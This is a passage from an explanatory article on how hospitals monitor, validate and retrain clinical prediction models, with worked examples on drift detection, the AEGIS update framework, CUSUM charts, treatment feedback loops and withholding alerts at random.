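It can be hard for outsiders even to tell which products contain AI. The Greek news site Newsbeast describes a 2026 study of 1,546 software entries in EUDAMED, the EU's database of medical devices. Of these products, 386 had AI functions, but only 28 were identifiable as AI from their database entries. A hospital is therefore unlikely to learn from the database that a product has been retrained.

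### AEGIS

Afdideh and colleagues, mostly at the Karolinska Institute in Sweden, designed AEGIS to turn these general rules into specific decisions. They published it in *npj Digital Medicine* on 13 October 2026, but the details here come from the March preprint. AEGIS supports the people who decide on updates and doesn't replace a regulator.

It uses both kinds of test set. The "Golden" set stays fixed, and the team never trains or tunes a model on it. The "Drifting" set contains the newest patients. After each round, these patients join the training data, whether or not the new version passed. In the sepsis test, each candidate then fell into one of four categories, checked in this order:

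| Decision | Condition in the sepsis test |
|---|---|
| Reject | Sensitivity or another safety measure is below its floor (65% for sensitivity) |
| Clinical review | Sensitivity is below 66%, specificity is below 60%, or performance has dropped too far from the first approved version |
| Conditional approval | Between 30% and 70% of the inputs have shifted, or there is a concern about fairness or explainability |
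| Approve | None of the above |

A separate alarm goes off if the version already in use does badly on the newest patients, if it does much worse on them than on the Golden set, or if more than 90% of the inputs have shifted. This can happen whether the new version is approved or rejected. Approval with an alarm means that a good replacement is ready for a model at risk, while rejection with an alarm means that neither version looks safe.

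Over 11 versions of the sepsis model, the rules led to eight approvals, one conditional approval, one clinical review and one rejection. The alarm went off twice, once for an approved version and once for the rejected one. The researchers also ran the same system, with different measures and limits, on a model that outlines brain tumours in scans.

This shows that the system runs and can produce every category, which was the researchers' stated aim, but not that its decisions were right for patients. The model's inputs summarised each patient's entire stay in intensive care, including the time after sepsis began, so the test has the same weakness as validating the first Epic model on all its predictions. The thresholds were illustrative, and a larger shift in the inputs can lead to a more favourable decision than a smaller one. For example, if 80% of the inputs have shifted, neither the conditional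 approval nor the alarm for major drift applies.

The margins are also small compared with the uncertainty. Only one point of sensitivity separates rejection from the end of the review zone, but if 10% of the 4,067 patients in the Golden set had sepsis, the standard error of the sensitivity would be about 2.4 points. Afdideh and colleagues recommend tests based on confidence intervals for samples below about 500 patients. For sensitivity, it would be safer to apply that limit to the number of sepsis cases.

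AEGIS protects well against bio-creep because the first approved version's performance remains a permanent reference. How it would handle the other causes of decline depends on the test data and the tolerances. The same is true of a change plan under FDA or EU rules.

| Cause of decline | A change plan would stop it if | AEGIS would stop it if |
|---|---|---|
| The label misses many cases | It requires chart review that looks for missed cases | The expert reviewers find those cases |
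| Patients or records change | It requires tests on recent patients | Enough inputs shift, and somebody then finds the reason |
| Coders start to label milder cases | It requires a check of the labels | The drop in specificity exceeds the tolerance |
| Treatment hides risk | The test set predates the first release | The Golden set predates the first release |
| False alarms become labels | It includes unaffected labels and a limit on false alarms | Specificity on unaffected labels falls far enough |
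| Each update is slightly worse | It compares every version with the original | The total loss exceeds the tolerance |
| The team reuses the test set | It limits the number of attempts or requires new patients | The team adds such a limit itself |

The coding row covers the earlier example of an insurer's new payment rule, in which the refitted model raised 2,140 false alarms instead of 340. On a fixed set with the old codes, its specificity would be 76%, down from 96%. That is still well above the 60% minimum in AEGIS, so only a strict tolerance for drops from the original would stop the refitted model.

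A team that rejects a bad update can also get a misleading alarm about the good model already in use. Before the first release, the 1,000 high-risk patients from the earlier example have 400 events, and the 2,000 patients at 15% risk, who never get alerts, have 300. The model flags only the high-risk group, so its sensitivity is 57% (400 of 700 events). Once alerts prevent 300 of the events in the flagged group, only 100 of the remaining 400 events occur there, and the measured sensitivity falls to 25%. A refit that drops the alerts fails on the Golden set, as it should. But the model in use now does much worse on new patients than on the Golden set, which sets off the alarm. AEGIS therefore returns "reject" with an alarm, its most serious state, even though the model in use prevents 300 events in every period.

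## Monitoring inputs and scores

Hospitals often learn what happened to a patient days or weeks after the model made its prediction, and confirming a diagnosis by chart review takes even longer. In the meantime, a team can monitor the model's input data and scores. These checks don't use recorded labels, so wrong labels can't distort them, but the checks can't detect wrong labels either.

### Checks on the data feed

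The simplest checks look for missing or impossible values. If 15% of patients normally have no lactate result and the share jumps to 60% overnight, a data feed has probably failed. A potassium level of 41 is probably 4.1 with a misplaced decimal point. These checks catch only faults that leave values missing or make them impossible, so they would miss a feed that keeps resending yesterday's blood pressures.

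Teams can also count predictions and alerts. A day with no predictions means something has broken. A sudden rise in alerts is harder to interpret, because it could come from a fault, an outbreak or a change in who is in hospital. Alerts from Epic's sepsis model, for example, surged at the start of the pandemic. Alert counts are a reliable check only when the number of very ill patients is fairly steady, and they miss faults that raise some patients' scores and lower others'.

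Faust and colleagues published a sample of the errors they encountered with Control Tower, the Mayo Clinic's palliative care model. Most came from the technical infrastructure. The database that supplied the model's data stopped responding during its nightly update, and one morning in January 2022 the update ran late and disrupted the scores. An upgrade to the record system also caused errors, and a restructured table of diagnosis codes broke a query. Retraining the model would not have fixed any of these problems.

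### Measuring how far a distribution has moved

The population stability index (PSI) summarises a change in a distribution as one number. The team divides patients into bands, for example by score, and compares the share in each band now, aᵢ, with the share in a reference period, eᵢ:

PSI = Σ (aᵢ − eᵢ) · ln(aᵢ / eᵢ)

The population stability index (PSI) is 0 if the share of patients in each score range hasn't changed. A rule of thumb from credit scoring treats values below 0.1 as stable and values above 0.25 as a major shift. Suppose 70% of patients at the invented hospital used to have low scores, 20% medium and 10% high, and the shares are now 60%, 25% and 15%. The PSI is 0.047, which counts as stable. But if high scores trigger alerts, nurses now get 50% more alerts for the same number of patients.

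The population stability index (PSI) depends on where the team draws the bands. The rule of thumb assumes that the same amount of movement matters equally for every model and that the sample is large. With ten bands and only 100 patients in each period, chance alone produces an average PSI of about 0.18.

A two-sample test estimates how often chance would produce a difference as large as the one observed. For continuous values such as heart rate, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test uses the largest gap between the two samples' cumulative distributions. For categories, the chi-square test compares counts. For each of the model's 126 features, the Mayo Clinic's system uses these tests to compare the latest two weeks of data with the training data.

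These tests assume that the observations are independent and that the reference period is a fair comparison. Two weeks in January will differ from a whole year of training data even if nothing unusual has happened. Testing many features also produces false alarms. If a team tested 126 features separately at the 5% level and none had changed, about six would still appear to have shifted at every check.

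Black box shift detection tests only the model's scores, so it ignores changes in inputs that the model barely uses. It also works well for label shift, because a useful model's scores change when a disease becomes more common. The method assumes that any change that matters will alter the distribution of scores, so it can miss changes whose effects on that distribution cancel out.

Tests on single features can miss changes in how the features combine. Suppose a fault gives each patient somebody else's blood pressure. The hospital-wide distribution of blood pressure stays exactly the same, although nearly every patient's reading is wrong. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) can detect this because it compares whole patients. It uses a function k that measures how similar two patients are, from near 0 for very different patients to 1 for identical ones. If a and a′ are two patients from the old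 period and b and b′ are two from the new one, then

MMD² = E[k(a, a′)] + E[k(b, b′)] − 2E[k(a, b)]

If nothing has changed, patients from different periods are on average as similar as patients from the same period, and MMD is zero. To judge whether a value is too large to be chance, the team shuffles the patients between the two periods many times and counts how often the shuffled groups differ at least as much as the real ones. MMD is only useful if the similarity function k reflects differences that affect the model, and it doesn't identify which feature has changed.

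### Estimating accuracy from the model's own scores

If a model is calibrated, its scores are enough to estimate its performance. A group of patients with predicted risks of 30% should contain 30 cases per hundred, so the team can count expected cases instead of waiting for real ones. For an alert threshold t:

estimated precision = average p among patients with p above t

estimated sensitivity = (sum of p above t) / (sum of all p)

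These estimates can reflect a change in the mix of patients on the day it happens, but they assume that each score still corresponds to the same risk, which is often what the team wants to check. In the earlier example, an insurer's payment rule led coders to label mild infections as sepsis. The refitted model's scores agree with the altered codes, so the precision estimated from them would be 39%, while the true precision is 29%.

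### Alarms about harmless changes

A statistical test measures how strong the evidence for a change is, not how much the change matters. If d is the difference between two averages in standard deviations, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of patients in the two periods, then

z = d / √(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)

A z above about 2 is significant at the usual 5% level.

| Shift in standard deviations | Admissions in each period | z | p value |
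|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 500 | 0.3 | 0.75 |
| 0.02 | 50,000 | 3.2 | 0.002 |
| 0.2 | 100 | 1.4 | 0.16 |
| 0.2 | 1,000 | 4.5 | Below 0.001 |

If the standard deviation of age is 20 years, a shift of 0.02 standard deviations means patients are about five months older on average. This is unlikely to affect a model's usefulness, but with 50,000 admissions in each period it sets off an alarm. A shift ten times as large goes undetected in a unit with 100 admissions. The PSI for the smaller shift would be only about 0.0004, so a team can avoid many false alarms by requiring a change to be both significant and large.

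Scoring the same patients repeatedly makes false alarms more likely. If each patient gets 20 nearly identical scores, 50,000 scores represent only 2,500 patients, and the correct z for the smaller shift is 0.7 rather than the 3.2 from a test that counts every score as a separate patient.

Faust and colleagues found that Control Tower's average score rose by 0.005% a day, a highly significant change that they called functionally small. If they meant percentage points, it adds up to about 3.7 points over two years, which might not be small for a model whose scores are mostly near zero. They also say that one team member may dismiss a 5% shift in a feature while another wants to act immediately. Their system ranks features by importance to the model, so staff can first check the shifts most likely to affect predictions.

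### Harm that leaves the inputs unchanged

Missed problems are a more serious weakness for retrained models. These checks use only patients' features and the scores calculated from them. If alerts change only the recorded labels, the features keep the same distribution, and so do the scores until somebody changes the model. A test with a 5% false alarm rate will then go off 5% of the time, however many labels are wrong. At the invented hospital, where half of the 900 false alarms led to a sepsis code, none of the input checks would detect the wrong codes.

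Some inputs may eventually shift. A mistaken sepsis code becomes part of a patient's history at the next admission, and an alert may prompt antibiotics that the model uses as an input. But these shifts appear late and look like ordinary changes in patients or treatment.

Control Tower could have this problem. It estimates the need for palliative care by predicting palliative care consultations, and the palliative care team monitors its scores. If a high score leads to a consultation that wouldn't otherwise have happened, the database gains a positive label even if none of the 126 input features changes. The developers intended to track which patients received palliative care, but other work took priority, so they monitored only inputs and scores. Tracking the consultations wouldn't have been enough, because the scores may have prompted some of them.

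Altered labels affect the scores once the hospital installs a model trained on them. In the example of the insurer's payment rule, the refit raises the number of alerts from 1,000 to 3,000. In the example with alternating scores, it removes every alert for the patients in the most danger. An alert count would show either change on the first day, but a team that expects a new version to behave differently may set a new reference level without investigating.

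Before switching to a retrained model, the team can run the old and new versions on the same recent patients and count who would gain or lose an alert. This comparison requires no outcome data. It doesn't show which version is right, but it identifies patients whose charts the team can review before the release.

### Retraining after a detected shift in Toronto

Retraining in response to a detected shift can work well when the labels are sound. Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts for the Responsible Deployment*, studied 143,049 patients admitted to general medical wards at seven Toronto hospitals between 2010 and August 2020. They trained a neural network on records up to 2018. Every 24 hours, the network used 91 features, such as laboratory results and transfusions, to predict whether a patient would die in hospital within two weeks.

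The researchers first compared several detectors on artificial shifts, and MMD applied to the model's outputs performed best. They then tested that method on real differences between patient groups and between time periods.

| Change tested | Result |
|---|---|
| Sex | No shift detected |
| Age | Shift in groups under 65, larger the younger the patients |
| Admission from a nursing home or another acute care hospital | Shift detected |
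| Type of hospital | Shift when a model moved from community to academic hospitals, but not the reverse |
| More sensitive troponin test | No shift detected |
| Changes in the number of BNP and D-dimer tests (blood markers of heart failure and clotting) | Shifts detected at one hospital |
| COVID-19 | No shift overall, but shifts in April 2020 |

The COVID-19 result shows how much the choice of period matters. Comparing the whole pandemic with earlier years showed nothing, while a 14-day window that moved forward daily detected the first wave.

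Some of the shifts came with large losses of accuracy for particular patients. With the BNP shift, for example, AUROC fell by 0.26 among patients with diseases of the nervous system. But detected shifts aren't always harmful. *Diagnosing and remediating harmful data shifts for the responsible deployment*, an earlier preprint of the study, defined any statistically significant shift as harmful, and reported one for patients aged 45 to 64 without a fall in AUROC.

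In the retraining experiment, the researchers replayed the records from March 2019 to August 2020 day by day. They compared a locked model, models updated on fixed schedules of 7 to 60 days, and models updated when the detector found a shift. Updating after a shift worked better than the fixed schedules and better than the locked model during the pandemic. Longer training at each update made the model worse, because it overfitted to the new patients and lost what it had learned from earlier ones.

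The size of the benefit is unclear. The article reports an AUROC gain over the locked model of 0.44 (standard deviation 0.02), which is almost certainly a misprint. Its AUROCs for different diagnosis groups range from 0.75 to 0.87, so even if the retrained model reached 0.87, the locked one would have scored 0.43, worse than guessing. Neither the article's key points and table nor the preprint contains a figure that could confirm the correct value. A gain of 0.044 would be plausible, but that is a guess. The main text also gives no number for the advantage over fixed schedules.

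The study is close to a best case for retraining. The researchers scored the model on recorded deaths in hospital, which are much less open to interpretation than sepsis codes but leave out deaths after discharge. The model was not in clinical use, so its predictions could not affect treatment or later labels. The records also end two months before CHARTwatch, the deterioration model, went live at St. Michael's, one of the seven hospitals. Subasri and colleagues list feedback loops among the risks of continual learning and call for prospective validation.

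Other details of the method may have made the results look better than they would be on a ward. The researchers tuned the detection threshold, the sample size and the amount of recent data for the shift-triggered strategy, apparently on the same 18 months they used to evaluate it. They also filled some gaps in a patient's data with later results, which a live model wouldn't have. They measured how well the model ranked and flagged patients but did not report calibration, so the study doesn't show whether retraining kept the predicted risks accurate.

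### Chest X-rays during COVID-19

The pandemic also provided a test of drift detection in medical imaging. Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, used 239,235 chest X-rays from a hospital group in Mississauga, near Toronto, and a model that detects 14 kinds of abnormality. They compressed each image to 512 numbers, appended the model's 14 outputs, and used maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) to measure how much the data differed between periods. The detector picked up the arrival of COVID-19 after a delay, while the model's average AUROC barely changed.

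This could mean that the shift was real but didn't affect the model's performance. It could also mean that errors in the labels, which software had extracted from radiologists' reports, masked a decline. Kore and colleagues warn that a shift in patients can make such labels less accurate, in which case a stable score is not reassuring. The team can't tell which explanation is right from the detector alone, but they can use it to decide when to have experts check some labels.

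Monitoring inputs can also show when a sample of expert labels no longer matches the current mix of patients. Suppose 8% of alerts for men and 20% of alerts for women are wrong, and a hospital reviews 90 alerts for men and 10 for women each month because that was once the mix of patients. The hospital will estimate an error rate of about 9%. If the mix reverses, the true rate rises to about 19%, but the estimate will stay at about 9% until somebody changes the sample.

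Sample size was a major limitation. Kore and colleagues created artificial shifts by replacing part of a sample with images of men. With 4,000 images in each group, the detector found a significant difference once they had replaced 40% of the sample. If half the original patients were men, that would raise the share of men from 50% to 70%. With 500 images, the p value never fell below 0.1. A large radiology department might collect 4,000 X-rays in days, but a small one could take months.

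Sensitivity also depended on which patients became more common. The detector caught a 5% increase in patients aged 18 to 35 but missed increases of less than 30% in patients over 65. A hospital relying on it might respond faster to changes that affect younger patients.

### What hospitals do in practice

The Mayo Clinic's experience suggests that routine checks can take little time. After six months spent building the monitoring system, four people took monthly turns checking it every Monday and Thursday. Each check took 5 to 10 minutes when nothing was wrong, or about 9 to 17 hours a year. Repair times were less predictable, since IT problems that staff would normally fix the same day took up to a week during pandemic furloughs.

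It is much less certain how many hospitals do anything similar. TechTarget's *AI testing, validation common but inconsistent across healthcare providers* describes interviews that the Center for Connected Medicine and KLAS Research conducted with 27 US healthcare leaders in May and June 2026. Of the leaders, 93% said their organisations had deployed AI from outside suppliers, and 92% of those organisations had evaluated it. Only 44% of the leaders reported having a dedicated data platform or environment for testing. Even if the 27 had been a random sample of health systems, the true share with such a platform or environment could be from about a quarter to nearly two-thirds.

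The interviews also don't show how many organisations monitor a model after its release. Some leaders used "validation" to mean checking that a workflow was effective, while others included accuracy, bias and drift over time. The most common tools were for clinical documentation (52%), followed by billing and coding (36%), rather than for predicting risk. These tools can still affect risk models by changing those models' labels.

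Researchers are still arguing for better monitoring, as in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025). Lack of resources is probably one obstacle. In the interviews, 11 of the 27 leaders named limited money, time or staff as a main challenge in carrying out their AI strategy.

### Responding to an alarm

When an alarm starts, the team should first check the data pipeline. They can look for a software release, a new laboratory code or a missing feed from around that time, and compare a few patients' inputs with their charts. Meanwhile, clinicians need to know whether they can still use the scores. Under the Mayo Clinic's protocol, they should be cautious if scores are a day old, and should not use the tool if an important input is completely missing.

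If the pipeline is sound, the next step is to find out what has changed. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues, in *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (2025), argue that a team needs to identify the type of shift as well as detect it, because the right remedy depends on the type. They propose software that does this without labels. For models based on medical records, *Considering the missing science of retraining and maintenance in medical artificial intelligence* (February 2026) lists coding conventions and documentation practices among the causes of shift. To find the cause, the team will usually have to ask ward staff or the coding department.

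Only then can the team decide whether to retrain. Dong, Wang and colleagues (2024), writing about machine learning in general, criticise the usual approach of detecting drift and then retraining without establishing whether the drift harms performance. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy* (2025), a review of the methods, likewise puts an analysis of root causes between detection and correction. For the changes discussed so far, the decisions might look like this:

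| What the team finds | Reasonable response |
|---|---|
| A broken feed or a renamed input | Repair the data and keep the model |
| More high-risk patients, with the same risk at each score | Keep the model and check that staff can handle the extra alerts |
| A change in practice that alters patients' risk | Recalibrate or retrain, if the new outcomes are reliable |
| A change in coding | Correct the labels before any refit |
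| No explanation | Review recent charts and keep the current model if it still appears safe |

Automatic retraining skips the first two steps. In the Toronto simulation, the detector triggered an update whatever caused the shift, so a broken data feed could have triggered one too.

Faust and colleagues would always retrain a model after a significant and sustained loss of performance, once the team has ruled out upstream errors. They suggest that routine retraining may also be good practice if staff have time, because it keeps a model up to date with current care. However, routine retraining would fit Control Tower to consultations that its own scores may have prompted.

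## Monitoring outcomes that the model affects

Once outcomes arrive, a team can compare them with the model's predictions, but the comparison is hard to interpret if clinicians have acted on those predictions. Measured accuracy can fall because the model is out of date or because treatment prevented the events it predicted. A rise can mean that the model has improved or that clinicians recorded diagnoses in response to false alarms.

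Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, show that a model's accuracy can appear to fall sharply while the model stays the same. They took a published model that predicts deterioration in hospital and simulated clinicians who treated flagged patients and prevented some of the events. As the share of patients treated and the success rate of treatment both approached 100%, AUROC fell from 0.86 to 0.24, because the remaining events were mostly among low-scoring patients, whom the alerts had not helped. An AUROC below 0.5 would normally suggest that a model ranks patients backwards.

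The three researchers had already presented this simulation, with a fourth colleague, in a 2025 *NEJM AI* article, *Challenges in the Postmarket Surveillance of Clinical Prediction Models*. In the newer paper, they object to each of the usual solutions. A hospital can withhold the model's output from random patients, but those patients may be worse off. It can track patients' health instead of the model's accuracy, but health may fail to improve because clinicians ignore the model or have no effective treatment to offer. Like Sperrin and colleagues, they argue that adding treatment as a model input isn't enough.

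### Cumulative sum charts

A model that gets worse slowly may never have a month bad enough to stand out. A cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart, a method from industrial quality control, adds up small problems over time:

S(t) = max(0, S(t−1) + x(t) − k)

Here x(t) measures the problem in month t, and k is an allowance that stops small random gaps from building up. The sum S can't fall below zero, so a long run of good months doesn't hide a new problem. The chart raises an alarm when S goes above a chosen limit.

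Suppose the invented hospital's model predicts about 83 sepsis cases a month, and x(t) is recorded cases minus predicted cases. The team sets k at 4 and the limit at 35.

| Month | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded minus predicted cases | 4 | −9 | 6 | 12 | 13 | 14 | 9 | 14 |
| S | 0 | 0 | 2 | 10 | 19 | 29 | 34 | 44 |

The alarm goes off in month 8, although no single month was more than 14 cases above the prediction. A higher limit would cause fewer false alarms but take longer to detect a real problem.

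The chart can't show what caused the extra cases. Patients may have become sicker, coders may have started to label milder infections as sepsis, or clinicians may have recorded the model's false alarms as diagnoses. A second chart with the sign of x reversed would detect too few cases, but it could also raise an alarm because the model was helping patients. If a new model's alerts prevented ten recorded cases every month, S would rise by 6 a month and pass the limit in month 6.

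Outcomes can also take too long to arrive. *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* suggests monitoring an earlier outcome as a proxy, such as five-day survival for a model that predicts 30-day survival. Treatment can alter the earlier outcome too, so this helps only with the delay.

### Monitoring untreated patients

If a team monitors only untreated patients to avoid the effects of treatment, the model still influences which patients those are. Suppose 1,000 patients have a 10% risk and another 1,000 have a 40% risk. The model predicts both risks correctly and classifies the high-risk group as future cases. Doctors never treat the low-risk group. They treat half of the high-risk group at first, and 90% later as they come to trust the model.

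| | Half of high-risk group treated | 90% of high-risk group treated |
|---|---|---|
| Untreated low-risk patients | 1,000, with 100 events | 1,000, with 100 events |
| Untreated high-risk patients | 500, with 200 events | 100, with 40 events |
| Wrong classifications among the untreated | 400 of 1,500 (27%) | 160 of 1,100 (15%) |
| Event rate among untreated high-risk patients | 40% | 40% |

The error rate nearly halves, although neither the model nor the patients have changed. But the event rate among untreated patients with the same score stays at 40%. *Monitoring machine learning-based risk prediction algorithms in the presence of performativity* (Feng, Gossmann and colleagues, 2024) therefore recommends monitoring conditional measures like this one. It proves that a team can ignore the model's effect on treatment if either of two assumptions holds.

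Conditional exchangeability means that, among patients with the same score, the treated would have had the same risk as the untreated if nobody had treated them. This is true if doctors decide whom to treat by the score alone. It fails if they also respond to signs of illness that affect the outcome, unless the team also adjusts for those signs.

Under the constant selection bias assumption, doctors can choose sicker patients for treatment, as long as the gap between untreated patients' event rate and the whole group's true risk stays the same over time at each score. Suppose untreated patients with a score of 40% have an event rate of 30%, because doctors treat those who look worst. If the rate later rises to 38%, the team can conclude that risk has gone up by 8 points, even though 38% isn't the true risk for the whole group. But if doctors start relying less on their own judgement and more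 on the score, the gap may shrink, and the chart will show a rise in risk that hasn't happened. Nobody can verify either assumption from ordinary records.

Feng and colleagues also designed a new version of the cumulative sum chart. It uses what statisticians call the score, which measures how strongly each outcome suggests that the relation between predictions and events has changed. (This has nothing to do with the patient's risk score.) If the team models that relation with a logistic regression, the chart's value is

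C(t) = max over s of ‖ Σ zᵢ (yᵢ − pᵢ) ‖, summing over patients i from s to t

Here yᵢ is 1 if patient i had the event and 0 otherwise, and pᵢ is the expected risk if nothing has changed. The vector zᵢ contains the model's prediction and any other features the team includes, and ‖ ‖ is the size of the sum. The start point s can vary because nobody knows when a change began. Multiplying by zᵢ helps the chart detect a change that affects only some patients, such as those with the highest predicted risk.

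To set the alarm limit, the team simulates many series of outcomes for the same patients, assuming nothing has changed, and chooses a limit that few of the series exceed. The limit changes with the mix of untreated patients. The team estimates pᵢ from earlier patients, starting with a baseline period, so any errors the model already had at that time count as normal.

In one set of simulations, calibration deteriorated most among the patients with the highest predicted risk. Detecting the deterioration took longer when clinicians trusted the model more, because they left fewer of those patients untreated. Ansari and colleagues object that the chart is weakest when trust is high, which is also when treatment distorts the recorded outcomes most. They add that the chart tests for a change but doesn't estimate the model's current accuracy.

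Retraining generally delayed the alarm. After a small shift, it restored calibration quickly and kept the model usable for longer. After a large shift, it was too slow to delay the alarm much.

### Postoperative nausea during the pandemic

Feng and colleagues tried the chart on 2,434 records from the University of California, San Francisco. They trained a random forest on data from January 2018 to May 2019 to predict nausea and vomiting after surgery, a prediction that helps anaesthetists decide who should get preventive drugs. They then locked the model and replayed later records as if they were monitoring it live, using the first 200 patients as the baseline. Monitoring started in mid-December 2019, and the alarm went off in late 2020.

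Several changes could plausibly explain the alarm. The department had changed how it gave anti-nausea drugs, the pandemic had changed who had surgery, and COVID-19 had affected many patients' health. The researchers assumed conditional exchangeability and accepted a 20% chance of a false alarm, so the result demonstrates the method but isn't strong evidence about that model.

They also monitored a continually retrained version from October 2020 and found no loss of calibration. Its AUROC rose from 0.54 to 0.59, which is still not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing. A well-calibrated model can still give clinicians little information about individual patients, so the lack of an alarm on the chart doesn't show that the retrained model was useful.

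### What to monitor

A companion paper, *Designing monitoring strategies for deployed machine learning algorithms* (Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2024), compares three things a team could monitor. Its example is a model that predicts readmission within 30 days. Clinicians use the model to decide who gets a follow-up appointment after five days. Negative predictive value, the counterpart of precision, is the share of patients classed as low-risk who don't have the event.

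| What the team checks | Advantage | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Average precision and negative predictive value | Easy to interpret | One group's decline can hide behind another's improvement |
| The same measures within chosen subgroups | Can find a decline in one subgroup | Needs more data before release, and tests more things at once |
| Whether predicted risks are too extreme in any subgroup | Detected problems fastest in the simulations | Harder to interpret, and may react to a very small group |

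The first two checks, unlike the third, have to weight patients to correct for unequal treatment. If 90% of flagged patients get a follow-up appointment, each flagged patient without one counts as ten, so a few patients can dominate the result.

The simulations covered 12 situations in which risk suddenly rose by 10 or 20 points, for everyone or for one subgroup. A chart that ignored the effect of follow-up detected the change fastest when everybody's risk rose, partly because measured precision had already dropped when the model was released. In other situations, it could be among the slowest. Randomising follow-up appointments sped up detection when the risk changed for patients with follow-up, but slowed it when the risk changed for those without, because randomisation left fewer patients in that group.

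The companion paper also warns of circular definitions, where the model's prediction influences the outcome it is meant to predict. For example, a hospital may be more likely to readmit an emergency patient because the model previously classed that patient as high-risk. The monitoring methods in the simulations weren't designed for this problem, since they correct for who gets treatment but assume the recorded outcome is true.

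### Adding back prevented events

Ansari and colleagues propose estimating how many events the model's alerts prevented and correcting its measured accuracy accordingly. For precision, the correction is

P(D₀ | A) = P(D | A) − CE / P(A)

Here A is an alert, D is the recorded event and D₀ is the event that would have happened without the model. CE is the model's effect on the event rate across all patients, and it is negative if the model prevents events.

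Suppose the model flags 1,700 of the invented hospital's 10,000 patients and 600 of those flagged have the event, so the measured precision is 35%. Clinicians treated 1,000 patients a year before the model and now treat 1,400. If treatment prevents an event in half the patients who get it, the 400 additional treatments prevent 200 events, and CE is −0.02. Without the model, 800 of the flagged patients would have had the event, so the corrected precision is 47%.

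The result depends on a good estimate of the treatment's effect. If treatment prevented an event in only 40% of treated patients, the correct answer would be 45%. The error is small because there were few additional treatments per alert. It would be close to zero if capacity were fixed, as in a full intensive-care unit where the model can change who gets a bed but not how many people do.

The method recovered the true accuracy well in simulations with a million patients and 100 clinicians. But in those simulations, information that only clinicians could see affected patients' outcomes without affecting which patients the clinicians treated. The simulations therefore didn't test the assumption most likely to fail on a real ward. The method also handles only one prediction per patient, whereas many sepsis models update their scores throughout a stay.

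### Withholding some alerts at random

Randomisation makes many of these assumptions unnecessary. The hospital computes every alert as usual but hides the alerts for a randomly chosen share of flagged patients. It should randomise each patient once per stay, because otherwise a patient whose first alert was hidden could trigger a visible one an hour later.

If the invented hospital withholds 10% of its 1,700 alerts, it has 170 patients whose treatment and diagnosis the alerts couldn't influence. About 80 of them will have sepsis, and the margin of error for the precision is

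1.96 × √(0.47 × 0.53 / 170) ≈ 0.075

So the team can estimate the true precision of 47% to within about 7.5 points. In the example where half of all false alarms lead to a sepsis code, precision among the patients with visible alerts appears to be 74%, which is much too far from 47% to be due to chance.

The same design can also show when treatment is working. In the earlier example, 40% of the 1,000 high-risk patients would have the event without an alert, and 10% would have it with one. If alerts were withheld for 100 of them, about 40 of those 100 would have the event, give or take 10, compared with about 90 of the other 900.

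Equal results are harder to interpret. If alerts prevented 200 of the 800 true cases and caused 200 of the 900 false alarms to be coded as sepsis, the two effects would cancel out, and recorded precision would be 47% with or without the alerts. The team would need to review charts from both groups to find either effect.

A withheld-alert group also provides better data for retraining. The team can train on unflagged patients and on flagged patients whose alerts it withheld, counting each withheld-alert patient ten times to restore the flagged patients' original share. The next model would learn a risk of about 40% for the high-risk patients instead of 10%. This doesn't correct labels that were wrong before the model existed, and the small number of withheld-alert patients makes the estimates less stable.

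A hospital that retrains every quarter would withhold only about 42 alerts before replacing each version, which leaves a margin of error of 15 percentage points. The care these patients receive also isn't a reliable measure of care before the model, because working with alerts may have changed how staff watch everyone.

### How many patients to leave out

*Holdouts set for safe predictive model updating* (Haidar-Wehbe et al., 2022) studies a broader version of this idea, in which the hospital sets aside patients whose care the model doesn't guide and uses their records to train the next model. These patients lose the benefit of the current model, but if the set is too small, everyone else gets a worse model after the update.

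Take a hypothetical holdout set of n patients out of 10,000. Suppose that being in the set costs an average of 0.03 additional events per patient, and that errors in the next model cost each of the other patients 0.75/n events. The total is

0.03n + (10,000 − n) × 0.75 / n

| Patients in the holdout set | Additional events among them | Additional events among everyone else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
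| 100 | 3 | 74 | 77 |
| 500 | 15 | 14 | 29 |
| 900 | 27 | 8 | 35 |

The best size here is 500. Making the set 400 too large adds about 5 events, while making it 400 too small adds 48. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues conclude more generally that it is usually better to err towards a larger set, because the loss rises at most linearly above the best size but can rise faster below it. They also recommend planning how to update a model before releasing it.

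The calculation adds up harm across all patients, so it doesn't determine whether it is fair to ask patients in the holdout set to bear more of that harm.

### The ethics of withholding

Ansari and colleagues argue that once clinicians rely on a model and it becomes part of standard care, withholding its output may put patients at risk or unfairly reduce the care they get. This objection is stronger when there is good evidence that the tool helps patients. For instance, Feng and colleagues cite research in which TREWS, a sepsis alert system, reduced deaths in hospital by making high-risk patients more likely to receive antibiotics.

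But retraining without a comparison group can also harm patients. In the high-risk example, alerts prevent 300 events in each period, so withholding 10% of the alerts leads to 30 more events. Retraining on the altered records removes the alerts for the whole group, which leads to 300 more. This argument applies only if the hospital intends to retrain. If it has a proven model and no plans to change it, it has less reason to withhold alerts.

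A hospital can also reduce the risk to patients by always showing alerts for those with the highest scores and withholding only some of the rest, although it would then learn nothing about the patients in most danger. Or it could withhold alerts for one month a year, which would affect fewer people, but that month might be unusual.

*Measuring Model Performance in the Presence of an Intervention* (Chen, Sjoding and Wiens, 2025) points out that pausing the whole programme would also give unbiased data. But an established programme often has its own staff, whom the hospital would have to furlough or give other work. Randomisation avoids this, because the team can keep treating the same number of patients.

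A staggered rollout is easier to defend for a new version. If the hospital can't install the new version on every ward at once anyway, it can choose the order at random and use the wards still waiting as a comparison. No ward loses alerts it already had. Wards differ in their patients and staff, though, so randomising a few wards gives a much less precise comparison than randomising the same number of patients individually.

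### Patients on either side of the threshold

Some comparisons don't require withholding alerts. Suppose the alert threshold is 30%. Patients with scores just below and just above the threshold are almost the same, but only those above it trigger alerts. If 29% of patients just below the threshold have the event and 21% of those just above it do, the alerts probably prevent about eight events per 100 patients. Researchers call this a regression discontinuity design.

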